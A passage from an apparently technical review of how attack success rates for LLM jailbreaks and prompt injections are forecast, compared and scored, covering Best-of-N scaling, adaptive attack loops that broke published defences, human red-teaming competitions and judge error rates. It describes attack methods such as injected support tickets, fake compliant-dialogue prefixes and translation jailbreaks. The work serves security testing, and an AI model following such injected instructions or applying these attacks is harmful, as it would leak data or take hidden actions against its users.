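The forecast is sensitive to α, which a tester can only estimate. If α could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the forecast for ASR@1,000 runs from 62 to 76 percent. Feng and colleagues calculate their confidence interval for the anchored form this way. They leave out the sampling error in ASR@n itself and assume the Beta distribution is the right one, so the true uncertainty is larger.

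SABER was tested on 12 combinations of three attacks, two models and two judges, again with HarmBench's 159 requests. Using 100 attempts per request, it forecast ASR@1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the 12 results in the main table average 1.66.) A simpler baseline, which puts each request's observed success rate into the formula for repeated attempts, had an average error of 12.04 points. Its forecasts are too low because it assumes that attacks can never succeed on a request with no recorded success.

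SABER's forecasts were also fairly accurate with fewer requests. Their average error rose from 1.7 percentage points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. Many product teams have test suites of about that size. Nine of the 12 main forecasts were too low, though usually only slightly. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5 percent when the measured rate was 88.6 percent.

The formula also explains how random text changes could overtake ADV-LLM, a rival attack, by the fifteenth attempt on GPT-4.1-mini. An attack with a larger α eventually overtakes one with a smaller α, however far behind it starts. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on 93 percent of requests and ADV-LLM on 75 percent. *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Beyer, Scholten and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety rankings of models can also change once a test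 counts repeated samples.

### Scenarios that never break

SABER's basic forecast always approaches 100 percent as attempts increase, because under a Beta distribution no scenario has p exactly zero. In a real product, a given attack may never work in some scenarios. For example, if the support assistant has no permission to read the password, it can't leak the password no matter how many tickets an attacker sends.

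Feng and colleagues offer a version of the formula for this case, in which π is the share of unbreakable scenarios:

ASR@N = (1 − π) × (1 − [Γ(α+β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α))

This curve levels off at 1 − π. In the earlier example, if 20 percent of the suite is unbreakable and α is still 0.3, the forecast for ASR@1,000 drops from 70 to 60 percent. π is hard to estimate because even a hundred refusals in a row are not good evidence that p is zero rather than very small. A tester who knows how the product works can often do better than a statistical estimate. For example, removing a permission that an attack needs is good evidence that its p is zero.

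Attack records often don't show whether the unbroken requests are unbreakable or just have a very small chance of success on each attempt. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts at each of 100 harmful requests on three open models, with a defence that had each model assess the request before answering it. The attack broke 67, 22 and 15 percent of the requests on the three models. On the second model, only 1.77 percent of all attempts succeeded, an average of about eight successes for each of the 22 broken requests and none for the other 78. These results are consistent with either explanation.

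Plotting the success rates of individual scenarios before fitting a distribution can show whether they fall into separate groups. If they do, a mixture of Beta distributions might fit better than a single one. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) uses such mixtures for ordinary AI evaluations with few trials but does not test them on attacks.

### Whether the exponent stays constant

SABER and the Best-of-N formula both assume that the exponent stays the same as N grows. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that it does not. His model borrows from the physics of glass, in which particles have to cross energy barriers of random height. The probability that one variation of a request produces an unsafe reply is:

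p = e^(−(A + H/T))

T is the sampling temperature, A is a barrier specific to the request, and H is an extra barrier whose height depends on the random variation. A and the typical value of H both differ between requests. Five numbers describe a model's resistance to the attack: the average and spread of each barrier across requests, and the correlation between the two barriers.

In this model, the logarithm of a request's average success probability p roughly follows a bell curve. Extremely hard requests are rarer than under a Beta distribution because, as p approaches zero, its density falls faster than any power of p. The groups of harder requests that would keep the average on a power law therefore become smaller, and the exponent rises slowly as N grows.

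Biroli fitted the model to five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested it over a long range of attempts on two of them, both from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. He used 400 requests from AdvBench. In the long-range data, the exponent rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and it did not level off. When he fitted the model to 100 variations per request and forecast the share of requests still unbroken after up to 10,000, the forecast was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.2. SABER's Beta distribution was wrong by a factor of 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger one. A plain power law was wrong by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the judge.

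These results are good evidence against a constant exponent, at least on small models, but the practical difference is smaller than the error factors make it look. If a forecast says 2 percent of requests will remain unbroken and 1 percent do, it is off by a factor of two, but the attack success rate is off by only one percentage point. On the smaller Qwen model, the Beta distribution was as accurate as Biroli's until about 300 attempts, by which time fewer than one request in a thousand should have remained unbroken.

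His method also needs many replies. To predict the outcome of 10,000 attempts, the long-range forecast used 300 replies to each of the 100 variations, or 30,000 replies per request. The main attack added noise to the model's internal representation of the text, which an outsider cannot do to a hosted product, but he found the same structure when he changed characters in the text instead. The direction of the error is the useful result for a tester. A rising exponent would explain why the Best-of-N forecasts were too low on the models that the attack broke most often, and why most of SABER's forecasts were slightly low.

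Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, report a sharper departure from the power law. When they added specially optimized text to the requests, the unbroken share on weaker models began to fall exponentially:

1 − ASR@k ≈ C × k^(−ν) × e^(−μk)

They explain the last factor, an exponential, by a minimum level of risk, μ. If the added text gives even the most resistant request some chance of succeeding on each attempt, μ is above zero and the exponential factor dominates at large k. On a stronger OpenAI model, the curve stayed close to a power law under attack.

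Biroli suspects that the exponential fall comes from the size of the test. Any finite suite has a hardest request, and once all the others have broken, the average follows that request's exponential curve. He drew random subsets of his own requests and found that larger subsets stayed on the predicted curve for longer before turning exponential. This supports his explanation for his own data, but he did not repeat the experiments of Halder and colleagues. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* uses a third shape, relating success to the attacker's computing resources with a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. These curves can look alike over a modest range of budgets, so a good fit within that range is weak evidence about success at much larger budgets.

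### Forecasting rare behaviours across many requests

These forecasts all concern repeated attempts at the same scenarios, but a company with many users also has to consider how varied their requests are. Suppose one request in 10,000 has a 50 percent chance of producing a harmful reply, and the others have none. A test of 1,000 random requests has about a 90 percent chance of including no such request, while 100,000 requests after launch will include about ten.

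In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict rare harmful behaviours from a test in which none appeared. They first measure the probability that each test request produces the behaviour. In most of their experiments, they calculate this probability from the model's token probabilities for one specific harmful sentence. This method can detect probabilities far too small to show up in repeated sampling, but it misses harmful replies with different wording.

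They then take the ten requests with the highest probabilities and apply the transformation −log(−log(p)). By extreme value theory, which deals with the largest values in a sample, the transformed values should lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of how rare they are. In a test of 1,000 requests, these ten points run from the top 1 percent to the top 0.1 percent. Extending the line to the top 0.001 percent gives a forecast for the worst request among 100,000.

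The team tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their base versions. With 900 test requests, the forecast for the worst of 90,000 requests was within a factor of ten of the true probability in 86 percent of cases. Across all test sizes, 72 percent of forecasts were that close. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the transformed values. Fewer underestimates are an advantage in safety work because underestimating a risk is more dangerous than overestimating it.

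A smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku was closer to a real jailbreak test. The team sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 requests and searched them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75 percent of cases, the method correctly predicted when the worst request would succeed on more than half of its attempts.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, because the number of attempts an attacker needs changes by the same factor. The forecast also depends on only ten points, so a different sample of test requests can change it noticeably. Still, the forecast gives a company an estimate of a risk that its ordinary test would have recorded as zero.

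Jones and colleagues assume that requests after launch resemble those in the test and that attackers do not adapt. Logs from a trial with real users can help with the first assumption but not the second.

### What a tester can extrapolate

The best-supported forecasts cover a tenfold increase in attempts, with the same attack, product, scenarios and judge. Hughes and colleagues forecast from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 and Feng and colleagues from 100 to 1,000, both with average errors of a few percentage points. A team with 100 attempts per scenario can therefore make a useful forecast of ASR@1,000, but has much less basis for a claim about a million attempts. Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success probabilities below about one in 10,000, and scenarios in that range determine how ASR changes with more attempts.

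A team can also check the method on its own data. With 100 attempts per scenario, it can fit the Beta distribution to ten randomly chosen attempts from each scenario, forecast ASR@100, and compare the forecast with the measured value. If the forecast is several points off, extending it to 1,000 attempts makes little sense. Even if it is accurate at 100 attempts, the forecast for 1,000 may be too low if the exponent rises, or too high if the remaining scenarios are unbreakable.

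These forecasts describe a whole suite of scenarios, but a company may care most about one. In the SABER example, about half of the scenarios that survived 100 attempts would break by 1,000, but the forecast can't be used to identify which ones. If the password leak is among the survivors, the team should test it directly with more attempts. If none succeeds, the team can conclude only that the success rate per attempt is probably below the limit given by the rule of three.

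Forecasts are also unreliable when repeated attempts are unintentionally identical. Zhang and colleagues found that one attack in their own software sent the same text every time to a model at temperature zero, so its hundred attempts amounted to one. They recommend counting the distinct replies to each request and dividing by the number of attempts. After they raised the temperature, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1 in their main tests. The ratio can also be low when the attempts differ, for example if a filter returns the same refusal message whenever it blocks a request. Errors by the judge are harder to spot, and they matter more as the number of attempts grows, because each attempt is another chance for the judge to mistake a failed attack for a success.

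A forecast can fail when the attack improves. Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with a long prefix of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the prefix alone succeeded on only 6.3 percent of requests. Best-of-N alone took about 6,000 attempts per request to succeed on 74 percent, and the combination took 274 to reach the same rate. A curve fitted to the original attack could not have predicted this improvement, because the prefix changed p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, for every request.

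## Attackers who change their method between attempts

Hughes and colleagues made their attack far more efficient by adding a prefix to it, and a real attacker can make similar changes between attempts. Suppose the stranger from the support-ticket example can send 100 tickets. Sending the same ticket 100 times relies entirely on randomness in the assistant's replies. Sending 100 random variations, as in Best-of-N, adds randomness in the wording. Both attacks are static, whereas in an adaptive attack the stranger reads each reply and uses it to rewrite the next ticket.

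Researchers also call an attack adaptive when its author has studied a particular defence and designed the attack to get around it. *PIPETTE* (2026), a paper on protecting agents from prompt injection, calls an attack "iterative-adaptive" if its text is revised during the attack and "defense-adaptive" if it is built around the defence. An attacker can do both.

### The loop

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, describe most adaptive attacks as the same loop. The attacker sends one or more candidate texts to the target, scores each by how close it came to the goal, and revises the most promising ones for the next round. A person can do this by hand, or software can do it by having an LLM write the revisions or by training an attacking model with the scores as its reward.

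The loop needs a score that shows which failed attempts came closer to working. Without one, the search is little better than random guessing. Nasr and colleagues therefore gave their rewriting model the target's outputs and a rating from 1 to 10 by another LLM. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a way of training agents to resist injections, describes an adaptive test in which the reward stayed at zero for most combinations of model and defence, so the attack software had nothing to improve on. The paper rightly warns that a failed run of this kind is not evidence of robustness.

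More information makes the search more effective. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) tested Google's Gemini models on 100 simulated scenarios. Within 150 queries, an automated attacker broke Gemini 3.8 Flash in 27 percent of scenarios when it could not see the model's reasoning and in 39 percent when it could.

### Why the formula for independent attempts fails

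The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. An adaptive attacker is trying to raise that chance, so each attempt needs its own probability:

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₖ)

If an attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding after all the earlier ones have failed, and that chance stays constant, ten attempts give a 9.6 percent chance of at least one success. If each revision adds one percentage point, so that the tenth attempt has a 10 percent chance, the total is 43 percent. In the second case, a tester who measured only the first attempt and assumed the chance stayed constant would underestimate the total by a factor of more than four.

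Revision can also lower p, for example if the attacker keeps refining a bad idea. Across a whole suite, the success rate per attempt tends to fall as a test goes on, even if the attacker is still improving, because the easy scenarios break first. So a curve that levels off does not by itself show that revision has stopped helping.

A tester can still apply the formula to whole searches, as *Cortex* does. Nasr and colleagues ran one search per scenario, found that results varied a lot between runs, and expected several runs to break more scenarios. A report that gives ASR@100 for an adaptive attack should therefore specify whether the 100 refers to messages or searches.

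### From 11 percent to 81 percent

The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted known hijacking attacks much better than the previous version. To test whether it would also resist new ones, CAISI organized a red-team exercise with the UK AI Security Institute. The team developed attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in AgentDojo's simulated workplace, then tested them on tasks it had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for the strongest known attack.

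Testing an attack on held-out tasks helps show whether it works only because of some peculiarity of the tasks used to develop it. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's other three environments, which the team had not used for development.

The team did all its adapting before the measurement and could then reuse the new attack on unfamiliar tasks without revising it for each one. An attacker could likewise develop an attack against their own account or a similar product, then send it to the real target once. A limit on attempts per user therefore offers less protection than the formula implies.

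Repeating the old attack could in theory have achieved the same increase, but its chance of success differed widely between tasks, and repetition does not help where that chance is zero. If the chance had been 11 percent in every scenario, about 14 attempts at each would have succeeded in roughly 80 percent of them. The 81 percent figure also leaves out the effort of developing the new attack, and CAISI does not give the number of attempts the red team made.

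### Published defences under adaptive attack

Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences. Some of these add instructions to the prompt, some train the model to resist attacks, some filter inputs or outputs, and some rely on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know about. The original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, the reported success rate was 2 percent with AgentDojo's static attacks, and adaptive search raised it to 96 percent.

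Against the defences tested on AgentDojo, the automated search could send up to 800 queries in each of 80 scenarios. Among the scenarios it broke, the median number of queries to the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence. Progress usually levelled off after 100 to 200 queries. These medians exclude the scenarios it failed to break within 800 queries, so they understate how hard a typical scenario was to break.

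The static results gave a team no basis for choosing among the defences. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini as the underlying model, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 0 percent of the time, both with no added defence and with each of seven defences. The adaptive search succeeded 75 percent of the time with no added defence and between 47 and 81 percent of the time with the seven defences.

The search also succeeded more often when the attacker knew how the defence worked. The defence MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request and checks whether it makes the same tool calls. On an open Llama model, the search beat MELON in 76 percent of scenarios when the attacker did not know how it worked, and in 95 percent when the attacker had its paper and code.

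The team also ran a contest with more than 500 participants. Participants and the search software both attacked 29 scenarios. The participants collectively broke all 29, while the software broke 69 percent. This comparison favours the people, because many of them tried each scenario and the software had only one run. Three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them broke 75 percent, and the other two scored below the software.

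These are severe tests, and in some of them the attacker could see a filter's confidence score, which a product would not normally reveal. The team wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken at all, not how hard this would be for a typical attacker. The results are therefore strong evidence against treating a low static score as proof of security, but weaker evidence about how often such attacks would succeed in practice.

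### Separating revision from extra attempts

An adaptive test usually makes more attempts than a static one, so some of the increase in success may come from the extra attempts. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides enough data to check this. The study took injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites and tried them on 1,024 tasks, with seven AI models as agents. Replayed once, the original injections succeeded on 0.49 to 4.00 percent of tasks. With up to 64 attempts per task and a revision after each failure, the success rate was 30.66 to 95.41 percent.

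Jensen's inequality gives an upper bound on the success rate that 64 independent repetitions of the original injections could have achieved. For GPT-5.5, which had a starting rate of 0.49 percent, the bound is 27 percent, or about 52 percent after allowing for sampling error in the starting rate. The adaptive attack reached 65 percent, so revising the injections must have contributed. The same is true of Moonshot's Kimi K2, where the bound is about 32 percent and the adaptive attack reached 95 percent.

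For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, the starting success rate was 2.05 percent, and repeating the original text 64 times could raise it to at most 73 percent. The adaptive attack reached 31 percent, which repetition alone may or may not explain. Making 64 attempts with the original text would settle the question, and teams that report an adaptive result should run this test as a control.

Success also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that only had to change the agent's answer succeeded on 41 percent of tasks, compared with 8 percent for those that had to change something in the application, such as a file or message.

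### Single prompts and conversations

Cisco's comparison of 15 proprietary models shows that which model looks safest can depend on the test. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) sent each model 2,006 single prompts and attacked it in conversations where the attacker could adapt after each reply. Attack success rates across the models ranged from 2.19 to 64.91 percent for single prompts and from 7.89 to 88.30 percent in conversations. The table shows six of the models.

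| Model | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |

Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate for single prompts, and Nova 2 Lite had the lowest in conversations. For eight of the 15 models, the rates in the two tests differed by more than 15 percentage points. All three Amazon models did better in conversations.

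The Amazon results look odd because an attacker who can adapt can always start with the same single prompts. The likely explanation is that the two tests used different attacks. They also used different units, with one counting prompts and the other counting attacks within conversations, which averaged nearly five attacks each. The difference between the columns therefore does not isolate the effect of adapting, because the attacks changed too. The comparison does support the narrower conclusion that a model's rank on single prompts is a poor guide to its rank in conversations.

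Conley and Chang tested models without the system prompts and filters of a finished product. Even so, turning on reasoning in Grok 4.1 Fast cut the attack success rate in conversations from 88 to 43 percent.

### A public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week competition that provides the largest body of evidence from human attackers. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. To succeed, an attempt had to make the agent carry out the harmful action and, in most scenarios, also give its user no sign of it. Participants could see the agent's response, rewrite their text and try again. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

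The attempt-level ASR ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The scenario-level rates were much higher. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35 percent) and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 0.5 percent figure averages about 12,000 attempts by people of very different skill, including their early failures, so it is a poor guide to what a skilled and patient attacker could do.

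Successes accumulated at a fairly steady rate for most of the contest, but for several models there were stretches when they came faster. Dziemian and colleagues think these may mark when someone found a strategy that worked and reused it. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks, all from a single participant, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Independent attempts would not cluster like this. Most of the effort goes into finding the first such attack, after which each new success takes little work.

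The organizers later replayed a selection of the successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on the others, whereas none of those that had broken Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also reports that attacks on robust models tend to transfer to weaker ones, but not the reverse. A team that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones may therefore overestimate the strong model's security.

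The rules gave participants more information than attackers usually have. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the injection and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, but each attack had only one turn to work. Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on the agents' vulnerability to such single-turn attacks, though the agents may also be vulnerable to attacks that no participant thought of.

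### When revision adds little

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, a June 2026 study from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I), found much lower success rates and little benefit from long searches. The study tested two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, with 7,826 harmful requests. It counted a response as harmful only if at least two of three judge models agreed.

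Static disguises, such as encoding a request, almost never worked. In 46,956 attempts on each model, they succeeded 85 times on Opus 4.8 (0.18 percent) and 21 times on Fable 5 (0.04 percent). The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 11.5 percent of requests to Opus 4.8 and 6.1 percent of requests to Fable 5.

The gap is smaller than these percentages suggest, because the static test counted each prompt as an attempt, while the adaptive test counted a whole search as one. The static test tried six disguises on each of 7,826 requests to Opus 4.8 and broke at most 85 of them, or 1.1 percent. The adaptive search sent up to about 36 prompts per request, judging by its settings. If the static attacks had also had 36 independent tries at their average rate, they would have broken at most about 6 percent of requests. That is well below the adaptive search's 11.5 percent, so better prompts did help,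 but they raised the success rate by a factor closer to two than to sixty.

Adaptive attacks that succeeded usually did so in the first or second round. Against Fable 5, the strongest attack had more successes in its first round than in any later one. The attacker writes the first-round prompts before seeing any reply, so those successes come from well-written openings rather than adaptation. A separate attack that rewrote each request persuasively, without feedback, succeeded on 3.7 percent of requests to Opus 4.8, about 20 times the static rate per prompt.

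AI4I concludes that extra rounds bring diminishing returns. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) similarly found that raising the budget from 10 to 20 attempts added very little on two open models, because the first ten had already broken nearly every request. On the Anthropic models, however, the success rate levelled off while most requests were still unbroken. The remaining requests may be very hard to break, or the attacker may have run out of effective approaches. AI4I's attacker was an open model, and its strongest attack stopped after three rounds.

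The Google DeepMind study by Kurakin and colleagues supports the second explanation, at least for injections. Their attack used 16 AI agents that shared notes and a total of 320 queries per scenario. Against Gemini 4 Argon, agents running on the smaller Gemini Flash models succeeded in at most about 1 percent of scenarios within 150 queries. Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon itself succeeded in 13 percent within 150 queries and 34 percent with all 320. A tester who used only the weaker attackers would have seen the success rate stay near zero and could easily have concluded that no attacker would do better.

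That test used harmless injected actions and switched off the safeguards outside the model, so the 34 percent figure does not measure how often attacks succeed against Google's products. In a smaller test on Gemini 3.6 Flash with those safeguards on, a different attacking model succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 queries.

Some defences have held up against adaptive attacks. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) presents an agent whose actions must follow a fixed policy. The attack success rate stayed at 0 percent through 100 adaptive queries per scenario, while it rose steadily for the undefended agent. The defence doesn't depend on recognizing injections, so better wording doesn't help the attacker. When an LLM chose the policy, however, attacks succeeded in about 10 percent of the banking scenarios. Nasr and colleagues left out a related group of defences, in which the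 agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of their attacks would have been certain to fail. They add that such designs suit only a limited range of tasks.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that extra training kept the attack success rate on two small models at or below 7.5 percent for each of six adaptive attacks. This is encouraging, but Meta SecAlign, which also depends on training, had a low attack success rate too until someone attacked it with a stronger method.

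### More attempts or better ones

When the success rate per attempt, p, is small, raising it tenfold improves the chance of at least one success about as much as making ten times as many attempts. A tester with a limited budget should therefore usually look for a better attack before repeating an existing one. Repetition is useful once the tester has a promising attack and needs to know how reliable it is.

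Suppose the team testing the support assistant can make 1,000 attempts. If it files the original white-text ticket 1,000 times and never sees the password, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.3 percent on that ticket's success rate. The bound doesn't apply to other tickets. The team could instead spend 800 attempts on adaptive searches and 200 on repeating the best ticket they find. If that ticket works 5 percent of the time, 200 repetitions should produce about ten successes, enough for a rough estimate of p. With a suite of scenarios, the team can develop attacks on some and keep the rest for measurement, as in the red-team exercise.

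If every search fails, the team can apply the rule of three only to whole searches, not to the 800 individual messages. For 20 separate searches of 40 messages each, the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate is about 14 percent per search. That is a much weaker assurance than 800 failures seem to offer, and it covers only attackers no better than the one the team used.

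## How scoring and counting distort attack success rates

An evaluator can count 800 failed messages as 800 attempts or as 20 searches. Choices like this can change a reported attack success rate by tens of percentage points, even if the attack and the product stay the same.

### One log, several rates

Suppose the team testing the support assistant makes ten attempts at each of five scenarios and gets these results:

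| Scenario | Successful attempts out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reveal the system prompt | 10 |
| Put a phishing link in a reply | 6 |
| Reveal another customer's address | 1 |
| Leak the database password | 1 |
| Delete another customer's ticket | 0 |

The attempt-level ASR is 18 out of 50, or 36 percent. Four of the five scenarios broke at least once, so ASR@10 is 80 percent. Only one scenario, or 20 percent, broke every time. The group-counting estimator gives an ASR@5 of 60 percent. All of these figures are correct for the same log. A team that made one attempt per scenario instead of ten could have recorded anything from 20 to 80 percent, depending on luck.

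A single scoring mistake can also change ASR@10 much more than the attempt-level ASR. If the judge wrongly marks one attempt to delete a ticket as a success, the attempt-level ASR rises from 36 to 38 percent, but ASR@10 rises from 80 to 100 percent.

### When two rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparing two success rates requires conceptual coherence, meaning that the rates estimate quantities that are meaningful to compare, and measurement validity, meaning that each rate measures its quantity accurately. By analogy, nobody would accept a medical trial that compared two-year survival on a new treatment with three-year survival on the old one. More patients would reduce the random error, but the trial would still be comparing survival over different periods.

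Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is the comparison of 392 replies with one, from a 2024 ICLR paper by Huang and colleagues. Huang's attack leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings. It collects eight replies under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picks the most harmful-looking of the 392 for the judge. The attack they compared it with, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), spends 500 steps searching for a string of characters to add to the request, but the test included only one reply to the final version. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would also give GCG 392 attempts, using strings from its intermediate steps.

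They also measured how often repetition succeeds without any attack. They took 160 questions from a published comparison of 17 jailbreak methods and sent each one, undisguised, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. At least one reply counted as a success for 83 percent of the questions. In the original comparison, the best method had reached 88 percent on this model with about 50 tries, and most methods were below 60 percent. The judges differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Still, anyone who presents a new attack should show that it beats plain repetition with the same number of tries.

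Changing the number of replies allowed per request can reverse the ranking of two attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on Vicuna, a small open model. An attack that repeatedly rewrites the request succeeded on 64 percent of requests with up to 25 replies per request. DeepInception, which wraps the request in a science-fiction story, succeeded on 32 percent with one reply. When both had at most five replies, DeepInception succeeded on 66 percent and the rewriting attack on 16 percent. The five-reply limit also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of replies may not explain the whole reversal.

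Many attacks have adjustable settings, and a published success rate often covers only the best combination. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested an attack that teaches the model a secret code and then sends the request in that code. They tried 36 configurations on the open model Mistral-7B. The best configuration succeeded on 81 percent of the requests and the average was 16 percent, but every request succeeded under at least one configuration. They recommend reporting all three figures. The 100 percent figure is high partly because 36 configurations give the attacker 36 tries at each request.

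Technical details of the test setup also affect the success rate. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) ran the GCG attack against Llama 3.1 8B with small differences in prompt formatting, numerical precision and the characters the attack could use. The success rate varied from 71 to 85 percent, and fell to 47 percent when they left out the system message.

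### Harmless requests and useless replies

A success rate can also mislead when requests in the test are not harmful. The 160 questions that Chouldechova and colleagues used were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies, but models answered between 31 and 52 percent of them without any attack. One asked how creators of adult content manage their online presence. In the political category, the original comparison had reported success rates above 80 percent on two OpenAI models. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for only one of the category's ten questions, while seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

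*Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, by the red-teaming software company Promptfoo, recommends first running the requests without an attack. If many already succeed, the requests or the scoring rules probably need correcting.

The definition of success can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues scored eight attacks with several judges. The simplest, keyword matching, counts any reply without a listed refusal phrase as a success. Another, an LLM, uses a published rubric to score how specific and convincing a reply is. One attack translates requests into languages that are less common in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its success rate was the highest of the eight under keyword matching, at 96 percent, and the lowest under the rubric, at 2.7 percent. When the team read 50 of the replies from Vicuna, they found that 31 only translated the request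 back into English.

The choice of judge also affected the results of the test that repeated undisguised requests. At least one attempt counted as a success for half of the requests under the rubric, 80 percent under a trained classifier, and all of them under keyword matching. An informal check by hand put the share at about 42 percent.

People who label replies by hand also define a jailbreak differently. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, counted a reply only if it gave specific, actionable help with the original goal. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), labellers counted any reply that tried to comply, even if it contained malicious code that would not run. The stricter definition suits technical instructions, which are dangerous only if they work. It suits harassment less well, because the text itself does the harm.

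### How judge errors accumulate

Suppose a scenario is unbreakable, but the judge wrongly flags a share f of failed attempts as successes. If these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

If f is 0.5 percent, the judge will mark about 39 percent of unbreakable scenarios as broken after 100 attempts each. A product that never failed would have a reported ASR@100 of about 39 percent, though its reported attempt-level ASR would be only 0.5 percent. The table shows how quickly this error grows.

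| Failed attempts wrongly flagged (f) | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2.3% | 2.3% | 21% | 90% |
| 5.8% | 5.8% | 45% | 99.7% |

However, the errors may not be independent. If a filter returns the same refusal message every time, a judge that gives consistent verdicts will score every copy the same way, so repeated attempts add no errors if the first verdict is correct. Errors accumulate faster when the replies vary or are partly incoherent.

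With more attempts, missed successes distort ASR@k less, while false successes distort it more. If a judge misses a quarter of successes, the attempt-level ASR falls by a quarter. But if an attack succeeds ten times in a scenario, one detected success is enough for the scenario to count in ASR@k. Unless the judge makes the same mistake each time, it will almost certainly catch at least one.

Attacks that rely on many tries benefit most from false successes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of the attacks tested, but the lowest after a correction for false successes. The correction multiplies the success rate by the share of flagged replies that people confirmed as harmful. This is too severe if a request has several flagged replies, because the attack succeeds if any one of them is harmful. The paper recommends collecting several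 flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first. Hughes and colleagues' main Best-of-N results are less exposed to this problem because people reviewed every flagged reply.

### How often current judges are wrong

Several papers from 2026 compare LLM judges with human labels. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) tested six widely used judges on two collections of replies. JADES performed best. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores how well the reply answers each. Timm and colleagues used three evaluators based on OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini and counted an attack as successful only if all three criteria were met. *ATTCK-R* (2026), a paper on multi-turn jailbreaks, gives estimates for its own judge.

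| Judge and test set | Failed attempts wrongly flagged | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues, 600 attempts | 2.3% | 23.6% |
| JADES, 400 replies including refusals | 5.8% | 9.5% |
| JADES, 330 replies without refusals | 3.9% | 8.2% |
| *ATTCK-R*, 300 conversations | about 12% | about 15% |

(The missed shares for JADES are calculated from the other scores that Mu reports.)

These rates depend on how the researchers chose the replies, so a team can't simply put them into the formula and needs to measure its judge on replies from its own product. For two of their four models, Timm and colleagues labelled equal numbers of flagged and unflagged replies. In an ordinary test, where most attempts fail, the share wrongly flagged would probably be lower and the share missed higher. The smaller set for JADES contains no refusals, which are usually the easiest replies to score.

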